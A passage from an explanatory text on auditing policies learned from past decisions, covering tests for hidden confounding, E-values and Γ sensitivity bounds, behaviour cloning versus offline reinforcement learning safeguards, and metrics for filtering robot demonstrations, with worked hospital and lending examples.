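Another test uses a *negative control outcome*, which the decision could not have affected but the suspected hidden fact could. If treated and untreated people still differ on this outcome after the analyst adjusts for the recorded facts, the adjustment has missed something.

In 2006, for example, Lisa Jackson and colleagues reported that before flu season began, older people in their study who had been vaccinated against flu were about 60% less likely to die than those who had not. The vaccine could not have prevented flu deaths when there was hardly any flu, so the vaccinated people must have been healthier to begin with. The gap was smaller during flu season, when a real benefit should have made it larger.

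For the hospital, the auditor might use how many days each patient spent in bed during the week before treatment. If treated patients had spent twice as many days in bed as untreated patients of the same age, they were probably sicker from the start. This test works only if the file's propensity model left out days in bed, because weighting would otherwise have balanced them between the two groups.

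Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because the hidden fact may affect deaths but be only weakly related to days in bed, or there may be too few patients to detect a difference. The auditor should choose the outcome before looking at the results, with a particular hidden fact in mind.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

If an auditor can't rule out a hidden confounder, the next best thing is to work out how strong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, does this for a risk ratio (RR), the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. For a risk ratio above 1:

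E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the risk ratio is below 1, the auditor inverts it before calculating the E-value. A risk ratio of 0.8, for example, becomes 1.25, and the E-value is 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25), or about 1.8. A hidden fact could explain away the whole benefit if it were linked to both treatment and outcome by risk ratios of 1.8, beyond what the recorded facts already explain. If its link to either one were weaker, its link to the other would have to be stronger.

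The auditor should repeat the calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98, the E-value for 0.98 is about 1.16, so a hidden fact only weakly associated with both the decision and the outcome could move the interval to include no effect.

In the hospital example, the misleading risk ratio is 32.8/14, or about 2.3, which has an E-value of 4.1. Severe illness is still enough to reverse the result, because it is four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones and raises the risk of death tenfold. Two such links can inflate a risk ratio by at most their product divided by their sum minus 1, which is (4 × 10) / (4 + 10 − 1), or about 3.1. An E-value of 4.1 is therefore safe or unsafe only in comparison with what people in the field know about possible hidden facts, and doctors often respond strongly to severity.

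### Bounds on what a policy would achieve

E-values concern the effect of one treatment, but an auditor usually wants to know how a whole policy would perform. Kallus and Zhou limit hidden influence with a number, Γ (gamma). It is the largest factor by which the hidden fact can raise or lower the odds of a decision, relative to the odds based on the file alone. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and larger values allow more.

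Leaving age aside, every patient in the hospital's file appears to have had even odds of treatment. Severe patients actually had odds of 4 to 1 and mild patients had odds of 1 to 4, so the true Γ is 4. If a record's ordinary weight is W, its true weight lies between 1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1). Here W is 2, so each record could stand for between 1.25 and 5 patients.

The 500 treated records must still stand for 1,000 patients in total. To find the lowest possible death rate if everyone were treated, the auditor gives each of the 164 deaths the minimum weight of 1.25. That makes 205 deaths, or 20.5%. For the highest rate, the 336 survivors get the minimum weight and stand for 420 patients, which leaves 580 deaths, or 58%. The same calculation for other limits gives:

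| Limit on hidden influence (Γ) | Deaths if doctors treated everyone | Deaths if they treated no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 24.6% to 49.2% | 10.5% to 21.0% |
| 3 | 21.9% to 55.2% | 9.3% to 28.0% |
| 4 | 20.5% to 58.0% | 8.8% to 35.0% |
| No limit | 16.4% to 66.4% | 7.0% to 57.0% |

The two ranges first overlap when Γ reaches about 2.3. Below that, the treatment looks harmful even after allowing for hidden confounding. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when its range is narrow. This is sound only if the auditor chose a large enough Γ, because a small one always gives a narrow range.

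Auditors can't work out the right value of Γ from the file. Kallus and Zhou describe a common guide, which is to leave out a recorded fact and see how much the propensities change. This can mislead, because the facts that staff record are not necessarily the ones that influence them most. In the hospital example, knowing that a patient is older raises the odds of treatment from even to 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6 to 1. An auditor who assumed that no hidden fact influences staff more than age does would set Γ at 1.6 and wrongly conclude that the treatment kills people.

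Kallus and Zhou use these limits to choose a policy as well as evaluate one. They name a baseline, such as the current standard of care, and look for the policy that compares best with it in the worst case the limits allow. If the baseline is to treat everyone and Γ is 4, treating no one could cause up to 14.5 more deaths per 100 patients (35.0 − 20.5), so the method keeps the baseline. They prove that, apart from sampling error, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline if Γ is large enough and the baseline is among the policies considered. In tests that combined the hormone study with its trial, ordinary methods could learn harmful policies, while theirs could improve on the baseline.

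The guarantee's value depends on the baseline. If the hospital's baseline were to treat no one, the same method would keep that policy too, although treating everyone would save 55 lives per 1,000 patients. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves a general version of this result. When the possible effects of a change range from harm to benefit, the best policy by this criterion keeps the baseline decision. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) looks for the tightest bounds that a given Γ allows, which can leave fewer cases undecided.

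Long trajectories are much harder because hidden influence can build up at every step. If it can change a weight by a factor of 1.5 at each of 18 steps, it can change the final weight by a factor of nearly 1,500. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, 2020) therefore concentrate on cases where the hidden fact affects only one decision, such as a patient's first treatment on arrival. They calculate the worst result a policy could have given a limit, also called Γ, on the hidden fact's influence.

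Their Γ, unlike Kallus and Zhou's, compares the odds for two patients with identical records, so it would be 16 in the hospital example (odds of 4 to 1 against 1 to 4). An auditor who reads that a result holds up to a Γ of 5 needs to know which definition the analyst used.

Other methods use different assumptions to allow for hidden influences at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes bounds for a hidden confounder that is "memoryless", meaning that its value at one step doesn't help predict its value at the next. This might be true of a nurse's passing mood, but severe illness usually lasts for hours. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that rewards stay within a known range and trains a policy for the worst case consistent with the records.

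*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) limits how far a hidden fact can change what happens after a decision, rather than how far it can change the decision itself. This limit may be more natural to ask a doctor about, since she may find it easier to say how much faster frail patients deteriorate than how much frailty affects her own choices.

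## Choosing between copying the past and trying to improve on it

A hidden confounder distorts estimates of what a different decision would have achieved. Behaviour cloning, which copies past decisions, needs no such estimates, so a developer who suspects hidden confounding may prefer it to trying to improve on those decisions. The cloned policy can even do better than the people it copies, because it can leave out some of their mistakes.

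### Which mistakes a copy removes

Suppose three loan officers each get 20% of files wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same file, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 20% of files.

When officers share some of their errors, a majority vote can be wrong more often than the individual officers. Suppose each pair among three officers makes the same mistake on a different 10% of files, and no officer errs alone. Each officer is wrong on 20% of files, but the majority is wrong on 30%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states that a majority's error rate is never more than twice the average error rate of its members.

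Adding voters helps less when their votes are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is equivalent to, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.2, forty officers are equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, and no number of officers is equivalent to more than five. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

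An archive usually holds one decision per file, but a model trained on it pools the decisions on similar files. If officers granted 80% of a certain kind of application, the model predicts a grant with probability 0.8. A policy that always takes the most probable action will grant them all, as a majority vote would. A policy that picks actions at random according to the predicted probabilities will refuse 20% of them, and so reproduces the officers' inconsistency. An auditor should find out which kind of policy the developer has built.

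### Models of human judges

A model fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than that person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality questionnaire scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. He fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When checked against those diagnoses, 25 of the 29 models (86%) were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. When he fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

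His explanation was that people rate the same profile differently when they are tired or distracted, and a regression leaves that variation out. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removed more of this variation and gave a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a model to the average lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33, because there was little random error left to remove.

Goldberg also quotes an earlier warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that such a model will copy any misconception the judges share. The admissions program at St George's copied the selectors' prejudice and applied it more consistently than they had.

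Robyn Dawes reported a similar result in 1971 for graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, though there is reason to doubt how much of the success belonged to the judges. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the correlations with the ratings that teachers later gave the students:

| Method | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 |
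| Linear model of the committee's decisions | 0.25 |
| Same three measures with random weights (average) | 0.39 |
| Same three measures with equal weights | 0.48 |

The three measures were a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The committee's figure is only a rough estimate because it rests on 23 of the 111 students. But random weights did about as well as the judges' own in Goldberg's data too (0.30 against 0.31). The models may have outperformed the experts because they applied sensible measures consistently, whatever weight the experts gave each one.

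In the one published exception that Dawes knew of, a 1976 study of lending, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers correctly classified 74% of the firms on average, and the models of their judgements 72%. Goldberg rescaled some very uneven financial ratios and reanalysed the data, and 72% of the models then beat the officers they were based on. Ranking the firms by their ratio of assets to liabilities beat both the officers and the models, with 80% correct.

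In Goldberg's data, a simple formula based on actual diagnoses had a correlation of 0.44, well above that of the typical model built to copy a psychologist's judgments. Predicting outcomes is often better than copying the experts when reliable outcomes exist for every case.

### A chess model stronger than the players it copied

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in sequences of decisions. They trained three models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. They then varied the *temperature*, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable move. At a temperature close to zero, where a model almost always plays that move, the 1000 and 1300 models reached ratings of about 1500, but the 1500 model did not exceed the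 ratings of the players it learned from.

The researchers proved that a model that exactly reproduces the experts' mixture of answers can't beat the best expert if every expert is equally likely to supply the answer to any given input. To beat the best expert, the model has to favour the common answers. In the chess games, favouring common moves raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder in different positions from one another.

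The third model probably failed because its training data had less random error to cancel. In common positions, the moves were more alike than those in the weaker players' games. The ratings come from games against a chess program, not against the people whose games the models copied. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is different from finding a move no human would think of.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later separated this effect from two others. The study trained a language model on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. Most of the experts' statements were false, but the false ones differed from expert to expert, so the true answer was usually the most common.

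The second effect can help when experts share misconceptions, as they often do. If people comment mostly on what they know, better-informed people contribute more of the archive on each topic. At a bank, for example, farm loan specialists might decide most of the farm applications. A model that copies the bank's decisions would then decide farm loans like a farm loan specialist and home loans like a home loan specialist. This doesn't happen if the bank assigns files at random. The third effect, combining facts that no single expert knew together, requires a common structure that the model can learn.

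### How small errors compound

A mistake on one loan file doesn't change the next applicant. In a trajectory, however, a wrong action can lead to a situation the expert never faced, so the copied policy has no examples to follow.

To see how much this could cost, let H be the number of decisions in a trajectory, called the *horizon*. Let ε be the probability that the copy departs from the expert at any given step, measured in the situations the expert reaches. Suppose each step can cost at most 1. The copy stays on the expert's path until its first departure, and the probability that this comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case it then loses 1 at that step and at each later one, a total of H − t + 1. Adding up the steps gives:

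expected loss ≤ ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

With 18 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limit on the loss is 1.71. It would be 0.18 if each mistake affected only its own step. Doubling the trajectory to 36 steps raises the limit to 6.66, almost four times as much. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published this result in 2010 and showed that losses can grow this fast in a problem with just three situations. The limit is usually written in the looser form εH², where ε is the error rate and H is the number of steps.

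One remedy is DAgger, a 2011 method in which the learned policy acts and an expert says what to do in the situations it reaches. This helps most where a single mistake is easy to correct. It requires an available expert and a safe place to make mistakes, so an archive of past decisions is not enough.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning can avoid the quadratic growth. They count trajectories that contain any departure from the expert, rather than individual wrong steps. The copy and the expert follow the same path until the first departure, so a departure is equally likely whichever of them is in control. If the total reward for a trajectory always lies between 0 and R, a departure can reduce the total reward by at most R, however many steps remain. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the share of trajectories with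 a departure.

That share falls as the number of demonstrations grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the horizon, if:

- the developer trains the model with *log loss*, which penalises it for giving the recorded action a low probability, instead of just counting wrong predictions;
- the expert's policy is one of those the model could represent;
- the same model makes the decision at every step, or shares its parameters across steps;
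- the expert always takes the same action in the same situation.

With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the loss is then at most 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and a δ of 5%, the copy's expected reward is at most 1.4% of R below the expert's, whether the task has 18 steps or 1,800. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the horizon H, so the loss can still grow in proportion to H, but not to its square.

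The researchers tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with trained programs as the experts. The share of the possible reward that the copies lost did not increase with the horizon. Results for generating text were less clear.

Hospital archives often break the fourth condition, because they combine decisions from many clinicians who treat similar patients differently. In the worst case, when each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed then grows with the square of the horizon, even if the other conditions hold. The loss also falls more slowly, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Training a separate model for each step can also bring back the quadratic growth. The second condition fails whenever doctors act on something the file omits, such as the colour of a patient's skin.

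If the expert is consistent, an auditor should ask for the share of held-out trajectories in which the copy differs from the expert at least once. A copy with an independent 1% chance of error at each step will differ in about 17% of 18-step trajectories.

### Copying a sign of the decision instead of its reason

A model trained to copy past decisions can match almost every recorded action and still have learned the wrong rule. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine give the example of a driver whose dashboard has a light that comes on when he brakes. A model trained on video that includes the dashboard can predict braking from the light. It may score better on held-out video than a model that sees only the road, but it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after somebody brakes.

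The same problem appeared in simulated tasks and Atari games. Policies trained to copy a player tended to play worse when the player's previous action was added to the screen image, even though this gave them more information.

The current dose can mislead a medical policy in the same way. Suppose nurses leave a drip unchanged at 90% of hourly checks. A model that always repeats the current rate will agree with the record 90% of the time, but it will never adjust the drip when a patient gets worse. The auditor can detect this by measuring agreement only at the checks where a nurse changed the rate, because this model will score zero on them.

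Removing the previous dose from the data isn't always right, because a safe new dose may depend on it. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a policy that could work with different combinations of inputs. They chose between the combinations by asking an expert about selected situations or by running the policy for a few trials. Both methods collect new information, which helps because the archive may contain too few cases where the brake light is on without a reason to brake, or off when there is one.

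### Why seeking improvement exaggerates rare actions

Improving on past decisions requires comparing actions, and a comparison favours whichever action has been luckiest. Suppose a treatment kills 20% of patients and doctors have given it to five people. The chance that none of them died is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such treatments, the chance that at least one has no recorded deaths is about 98% (1 − 0.67¹⁰).

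Suppose 10% of patients die on the usual treatment, which has thousands of records, so its estimated death rate is accurate. Several rare treatments each have a death rate of 20% but only a few records, so at least one will probably have no recorded deaths by chance. A learner that picks the action with the best recorded results will usually switch everyone to such a treatment. It will forecast no deaths, but twice as many patients will die as before.

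More records of each treatment help, but less quickly than one might hope. With 50 trials of each of the ten treatments, a perfect record is almost impossible, yet there is still a 17% chance that at least one treatment appears to kill fewer than 10% of patients.

In a trajectory, the exaggeration spreads backwards. Many methods estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

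Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

If a learner overestimates the value of one rare action at noon, it will overestimate every earlier decision that leads to noon too. A neural network also estimates values for actions that nobody has taken, and the archive has no records that could correct those estimates. An online learner would try such an action and get a lower reward than it predicted, but an offline learner can't run that test.

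### Three safeguards

The main offline methods limit this exaggeration in different ways. Suppose doctors have treated 250 similar patients. They gave treatment A to 145, of whom 29 died (20%), and B to 100, of whom 10 died (10%). They gave C to five, who all survived, although C's true death rate is 20%.

*Conservative Q-learning*, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the estimated value of actions that the policy chooses more often than past decision-makers did. During training, it lowers the highest estimates and raises those of recorded actions. In a simple version for a single decision, the penalty for always choosing an action is α(1/β − 1), where β is the action's share of past decisions and α sets the penalty's strength. With α at 0.01, the penalty lowers the estimated survival rate by less than 1 percentage point for A, 1.5 points for B and 49 points for C.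 The estimates become 79%, 88.5% and 51%, so the method chooses B. With α at 0.001, C would lose only 4.9 points, and the method would choose C.

*Implicit Q-learning*, from Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues (2021), avoids wild guesses about unrecorded actions by never estimating their value. For each situation, it averages the values of the recorded actions, giving more weight to high values, so the result falls between the ordinary average and the best value. It then copies the recorded decisions, with more weight on those that did better than this weighted average. But C was recorded, so its five lucky results count in its favour. If each 10-point gain in estimated survival multiplies a decision's weight by e (about 2.7), the policy gives C to 8% of patients, up from 2%.

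*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), from Romain Laroche and colleagues (2019), changes a decision only where there are enough records. The developer sets a minimum count, say 50. Wherever an action has fewer records than that, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the behaviour policy did, and gives the remaining probability to the best of the other actions. Here the new policy keeps C at 2% and moves the other 98% to B.

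| Policy | Share given A | Share given B | Share given C | True death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 58% | 40% | 2% | 16.0% |
| No safeguard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Conservative Q-learning (α = 0.01) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning (weights as above) | 32% | 60% | 8% | 14.0% |
| SPIBB (minimum of 50) | 0% | 98% | 2% | 10.2% |

The order of the last three depends on the settings, so the table doesn't show that one method is generally safer. An auditor should ask how the developer chose the settings and whether different settings would change the policy much.

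The methods also need different coverage. For conservative Q-learning, the records must cover some better policy well, including the situations it would lead to, but they needn't include every action. Without that coverage, the penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. Implicit Q-learning needs good actions to appear often enough to affect its benchmark. These needn't come from a single successful trajectory, because the method can combine a good beginning from one patient's record with a good ending from another's if both patients passed through similar situations.

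For each kind of case, SPIBB can use an action more often only if the data contain a minimum number of records of that action. With 25 actions, 100 kinds of patient and a minimum of 50 records, covering every combination would take at least 125,000 decisions. SPIBB also needs the behaviour policy's probability of choosing each action in each kind of case, either logged or estimated. It guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy will be at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy, but this guarantee can be weak when the minimum is low.

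None of these safeguards protects against hidden confounding. In the earlier example where the treatment appeared to double the risk of death, doctors had treated 500 patients and left 500 untreated. Both decisions had excellent coverage, so all three methods could move towards treating nobody.

Schmähling, Burkhardt and Windisch (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the cautious choice of staying close to the behaviour policy can be harmful when that policy is poor. They suggest improving the data while collecting it. For instance, a machine that aligns a lens may zigzag towards the right position. Their method looks for shortcuts in the machine's recorded movements and tries them during later runs, while the original program remains in charge, but hospitals could seldom experiment this freely.

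### Good behaviour under the wrong reward

A policy's good performance doesn't necessarily mean that the developer chose a sensible reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Anqi Li and colleagues trained offline methods on standard robot datasets after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with the sign reversed. On many datasets, the policies still performed well and safely, even though one would expect reversed rewards to lead to poor performance.

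Their explanation combines the learner's caution with the way people collect data. One of the simulated robots hops on a single leg, and each recording stops when it falls, so long recordings show a robot that stayed upright. A cautious learner avoids situations with little data, so it tries to remain where the recordings continue, which means it has to keep hopping almost regardless of the reward. The effect was weaker for a simulated running robot whose recordings all have the same length.

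The researchers see this as a possible advantage, since a developer could choose data that steers a policy towards safe behaviour even if the reward is imperfect. But data can steer a policy just as strongly towards harmful behaviour. If doctors never offered a treatment to patients over 80, a cautious learner will not offer it to them either, even if the reward counts every patient's survival equally.

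A long record can also be a good sign or a bad one. A robot's recording ends when the robot fails, but a hospital stay may end because the patient has recovered. If the sickest patients have the longest records, a policy that tends to stay where data is plentiful could favour keeping people in hospital.

An auditor can test whether the reward shaped the policy's behaviour by asking the developer to retrain the policy with all rewards set to zero, and again with the rewards reversed. If all the versions behave alike, the behaviour comes mainly from the data and the method's caution, and the developer can't cite the reward as evidence that the policy was trained towards the right goal. The test is most informative for long trajectories. A policy can't prolong a single loan decision, so reversing the reward should change the policy wherever officers both granted and refused similar applications.

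### Choosing a method

Kumar, Hong and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that offline reinforcement learning can beat cloning, even on expert data, when rewards come only at the end of a task or when only a few decisions are critical. For example, a robot crossing a building can take many paths down a corridor but has to steer accurately through the doorways. Cloning treats both kinds of step alike, while rewards help a learner identify the doorways as critical. In robot, maze and Atari tasks, offline methods trained on sufficiently varied, imperfect data could also beat cloning trained on the same amount of expert data. The offline methods needed careful tuning, which is difficult when a developer can't try the policy out.

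Recent comparisons make offline learning's advantage over cloning look less dependable. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, by Seohong Park and colleagues (2025), tested offline methods on hard simulated tasks with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many stopped improving well short of fully solving the tasks, which the researchers attribute to long horizons. Methods that shortened the effective horizon did better. Offline learning therefore has more to gain over cloning on long tasks in theory, but errors in its estimates also have more chances to build up.

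Schmähling and colleagues cite several studies in which the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of algorithm. In Frost and colleagues' diabetes simulator, for example, both cloning and offline learning performed worse than the clinician with four-hour intervals. A developer who compares methods on one badly prepared dataset may be choosing between bad policies.

| What the archive contains | Reasonable first choice | What to check |
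|---|---|---|
| Skilled decisions, no reliable outcomes | Cloning that takes the most probable action | Shared bias, and agreement where the expert changed course |
| Decisions of mixed quality, no reliable outcomes | Cloning after removing bad examples | Whether anyone can recognise a bad example |
| Single decisions, with outcomes for every option in similar cases | Predicting the outcome of each option | Hidden confounders and the choice of outcome |
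| Long trajectories of mixed quality, with trustworthy rewards | Conservative or implicit Q-learning, compared with cloning | Coverage, settings, and results with the rewards reversed |
| A few kinds of case, many records of each, and a costly risk of doing worse than now | SPIBB | The minimum count and the estimated behaviour policy |
| Decisions from a fixed rule, or no examples of the better action | Keeping the present policy while collecting new data | Whether a small trial would be safe |

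For the lender with 10,000 applications, each decision is a single step, so errors don't compound. Cloning the officers' decisions would make lending more consistent but would keep any prejudice they share. Predicting default is more promising if the lender has granted some loans at random. Without those loans, the archive can directly support at most a stricter policy that refuses some of the 6,000 applicants the officers approved.

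## Scoring and filtering the examples to be copied

Developers who plan to copy past decisions can often get a better policy by removing the bad ones first. Few have time to watch 50,000 recordings of a robot arm, so they calculate a score for each demonstration, called a *curation metric*, and keep the demonstrations that score well. Most research on these metrics comes from robotics, where researchers can train a policy on the demonstrations they kept and count how often it completes the task.

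### Why quality depends on the learner

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, define the quality of a dataset by what happens after training:

quality = −D(situations the trained policy reaches, situations the expert reaches)

D measures how far apart the two sets of situations are, so quality reaches its maximum of zero when the policy encounters the same situations the expert would have. The trained policy depends on the demonstrator, the number of demonstrations and the learning method, so the same recordings can suit one method and not another. For example, if half the operators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a model that can only output an average action will steer straight into it, but a model that can represent both routes can pick either.

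Variety in the data doesn't always help. When the researchers disturbed a simulated robot controlled by a script, the policies trained on its demonstrations generally improved, up to a point. When they instead added noise to the script's actions, the robot reached a similar range of positions, but the policies did somewhat worse with many demonstrations and much worse with few.

They also measured recordings by people of different skill on two tasks from robomimic, fitting a square nut over a peg and moving a can:

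| Recordings | Success with nut | Variance of actions with nut | Steps with nut | Success with can | Steps with can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | 58% | 0.073 | 150 | 96% | 115 |
| Better | 36% | 0.062 | 190 | 56% | 140 |
| Okay | 12% | 0.099 | 250 | 40% | 180 |
| Worse | 2% | 0.061 | 350 | 22% | 300 |

The proficient group supplied 200 demonstrations and the others 100 each, which explains part of its lead. Actions in similar situations should vary more when people act inconsistently, but the worst nut recordings had the lowest variance. The researchers suspect that people gripped different parts of the nut, a difference that comparing single moments can miss. Recording length, a much cruder measure, ranked all four groups correctly on both tasks.

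### Scores that need only the recordings

The simplest metrics measure how smoothly the arm moved. A Fourier transform splits a movement into slow and fast components, and a hesitant or shaky hand adds fast ones. *Spectral arc length* summarises the components of the arm's speed. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, use the gripper's position instead. They square the size of each component, add up the squares over all frequencies and all three spatial dimensions, and treat a low total as a sign of quality.

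Outlier metrics measure how much each demonstration differs from the rest. An *isolation forest* repeatedly splits the demonstrations at random values of features such as average speed. An unusual demonstration ends up alone after only a few splits and gets a low score. A *nearest-neighbour* metric (kNN) measures the distance from each demonstration to the ones most similar to it. Both methods rely on most of the archive being good. If 70% of operators make the same mistake, the correct demonstrations are the outliers.

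*Mutual information* measures how much the situation reveals about the action. Suppose a cup is equally often on the left and on the right. If an operator always reaches towards it, the mutual information is 1 bit. If she reaches the wrong way a quarter of the time, it falls to about 0.19 bits, and if she always reaches left, it is zero. But an operator who always reaches away from the cup also scores 1 bit, so the measure can't detect a consistent mistake. Hejna and colleagues use mutual information to rank demonstrations in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025). They warn that their method, DemInf, would need changes before it is used on several tasks at once, because it might keep only the easiest ones.

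### Scores based on the trained policy

Other metrics estimate how each demonstration affects the policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do this in four steps:

1. train a policy on all the demonstrations and let it attempt the task several times;
2. score each attempt +1 for a success and −1 for a failure;
3. estimate how much more likely the policy's actions in each attempt would have been if one demonstration had counted slightly more in training;
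4. multiply that estimate by the attempt's score and average over all attempts.

Suppose 12 of 20 attempts succeed, and giving one demonstration more weight would raise the likelihood of the actions by 0.5 units in each successful attempt and 1.0 in each failed one. The demonstration's score is (12 × 0.5 − 8 × 1.0)/20 = −0.1, so removing it should improve the policy. Step 3 uses influence functions, which avoid retraining the policy for every demonstration. They estimate the effect of a small change, so they may be less reliable when a developer removes half the archive at once.

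Agia and colleagues report that policies trained on less than 33% of the data, chosen with CUPID, could match the best available on robomimic. But when Sojib and colleagues used CUPID to remove half the demonstrations in eight experiments, average success was 53%, compared with 58% without filtering. They were comparing CUPID with a competing metric of their own, and they didn't train policies on a random half of the demonstrations, so the drop may come partly from having less data.

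*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) estimates what each example adds to the policy's performance. One version trains many policies on random parts of the archive. If policies trained with a certain group of examples succeed 52% of the time and those trained without it succeed 47% of the time, the group adds about 5 percentage points to the success rate. A faster version calculates how performance would change with the weight of each example, without training all those policies.

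Because attempts on a real robot are slow and sometimes dangerous, DataMIL replaces the success rate with the policy's error in predicting held-out demonstrations. This error can be a poor guide to success, as the robomimic results showed, but it may be good enough for choosing data. In a simulated test that kept the top 10% of an archive covering many tasks, choosing by prediction error led to only slightly lower success than choosing by actual attempts. Policies trained on the selected data succeeded about seven times as often as those trained on the whole archive. Much of the data the method dropped may have been irrelevant to the task rather than bad.

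Adding up separate scores can also understate the value of rare examples. If two demonstrations show the same unusual grasp, removing either one may barely affect the policy's performance, while removing both leaves the policy with no example of that grasp.

### One score for a whole dataset

A developer may want to know how good an archive is before choosing between cloning and offline reinforcement learning. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, propose the *Bellman-Wasserstein distance* for this. It uses a model, Q, trained on the archive to predict the total reward that follows an action. For a recorded action a and a random action a′ in the same situation s, the cost is:

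Q(s, a′) − ‖a′ − a‖²

The score is the lowest average cost over all ways of pairing recorded actions with random ones, and a higher score is supposed to mean better data. The researchers describe it as a distance from random behaviour, but in this formula a larger gap between paired actions lowers the score. The score probably rises with data quality because Q does.

The score was tested against the average performance of seven learning methods on each of 15 datasets for three simulated robots. It correlated with that average more strongly than the alternatives did. But it ranked two datasets for the one-legged hopping robot in the wrong order, giving them 306 and 238 although the learning methods did better on the second (76 against 62).

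An auditor can start with a simpler measure, the average recorded reward. In the published results, it ranks the five datasets for each robot in exactly the same order as the new score, including the mistake. Both measures need recorded rewards, and neither identifies which demonstrations to remove.

### An audit of seven metrics

In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) asked whether metrics find bad demonstrations and whether removing those demonstrations improves the policy. In his simulation, a robot arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. He generated clean demonstrations with a script that almost always succeeds, then damaged 40% of them without marking which ones in the data used by the metrics.

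He ran the test with two kinds of defect. The subtle defects were shaky movement, a fast tremor, a recording cut to about half its length, and a detour. The other kind was a wrong action at a decisive moment, when the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way to the goal.

The metrics included smoothness, length, an isolation forest and kNN. Entropy measured how much the actions varied, with more variation counted as better. The ensemble combined several features of the actions, and trajectory alignment compared each demonstration's path with the typical one. Only kNN and trajectory alignment used the situations the robot encountered as well as its actions.

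Bedi measured detection by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen clean demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen defective one. If three clean demonstrations score 9, 7 and 4 and two defective ones score 5 and 2, the clean one scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect metric gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a metric that always ranks the defective demonstration higher gets 0.

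For each metric, he then trained a cloned policy on 150 of the demonstrations that metric kept, so that no policy had an advantage from more data. Each policy made 50 attempts, and he repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

| Data used for training | AUROC, subtle defects | Task success, subtle defects | AUROC, wrong action | Task success, wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations only | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |
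| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| kNN | 0.87 | Not reported | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
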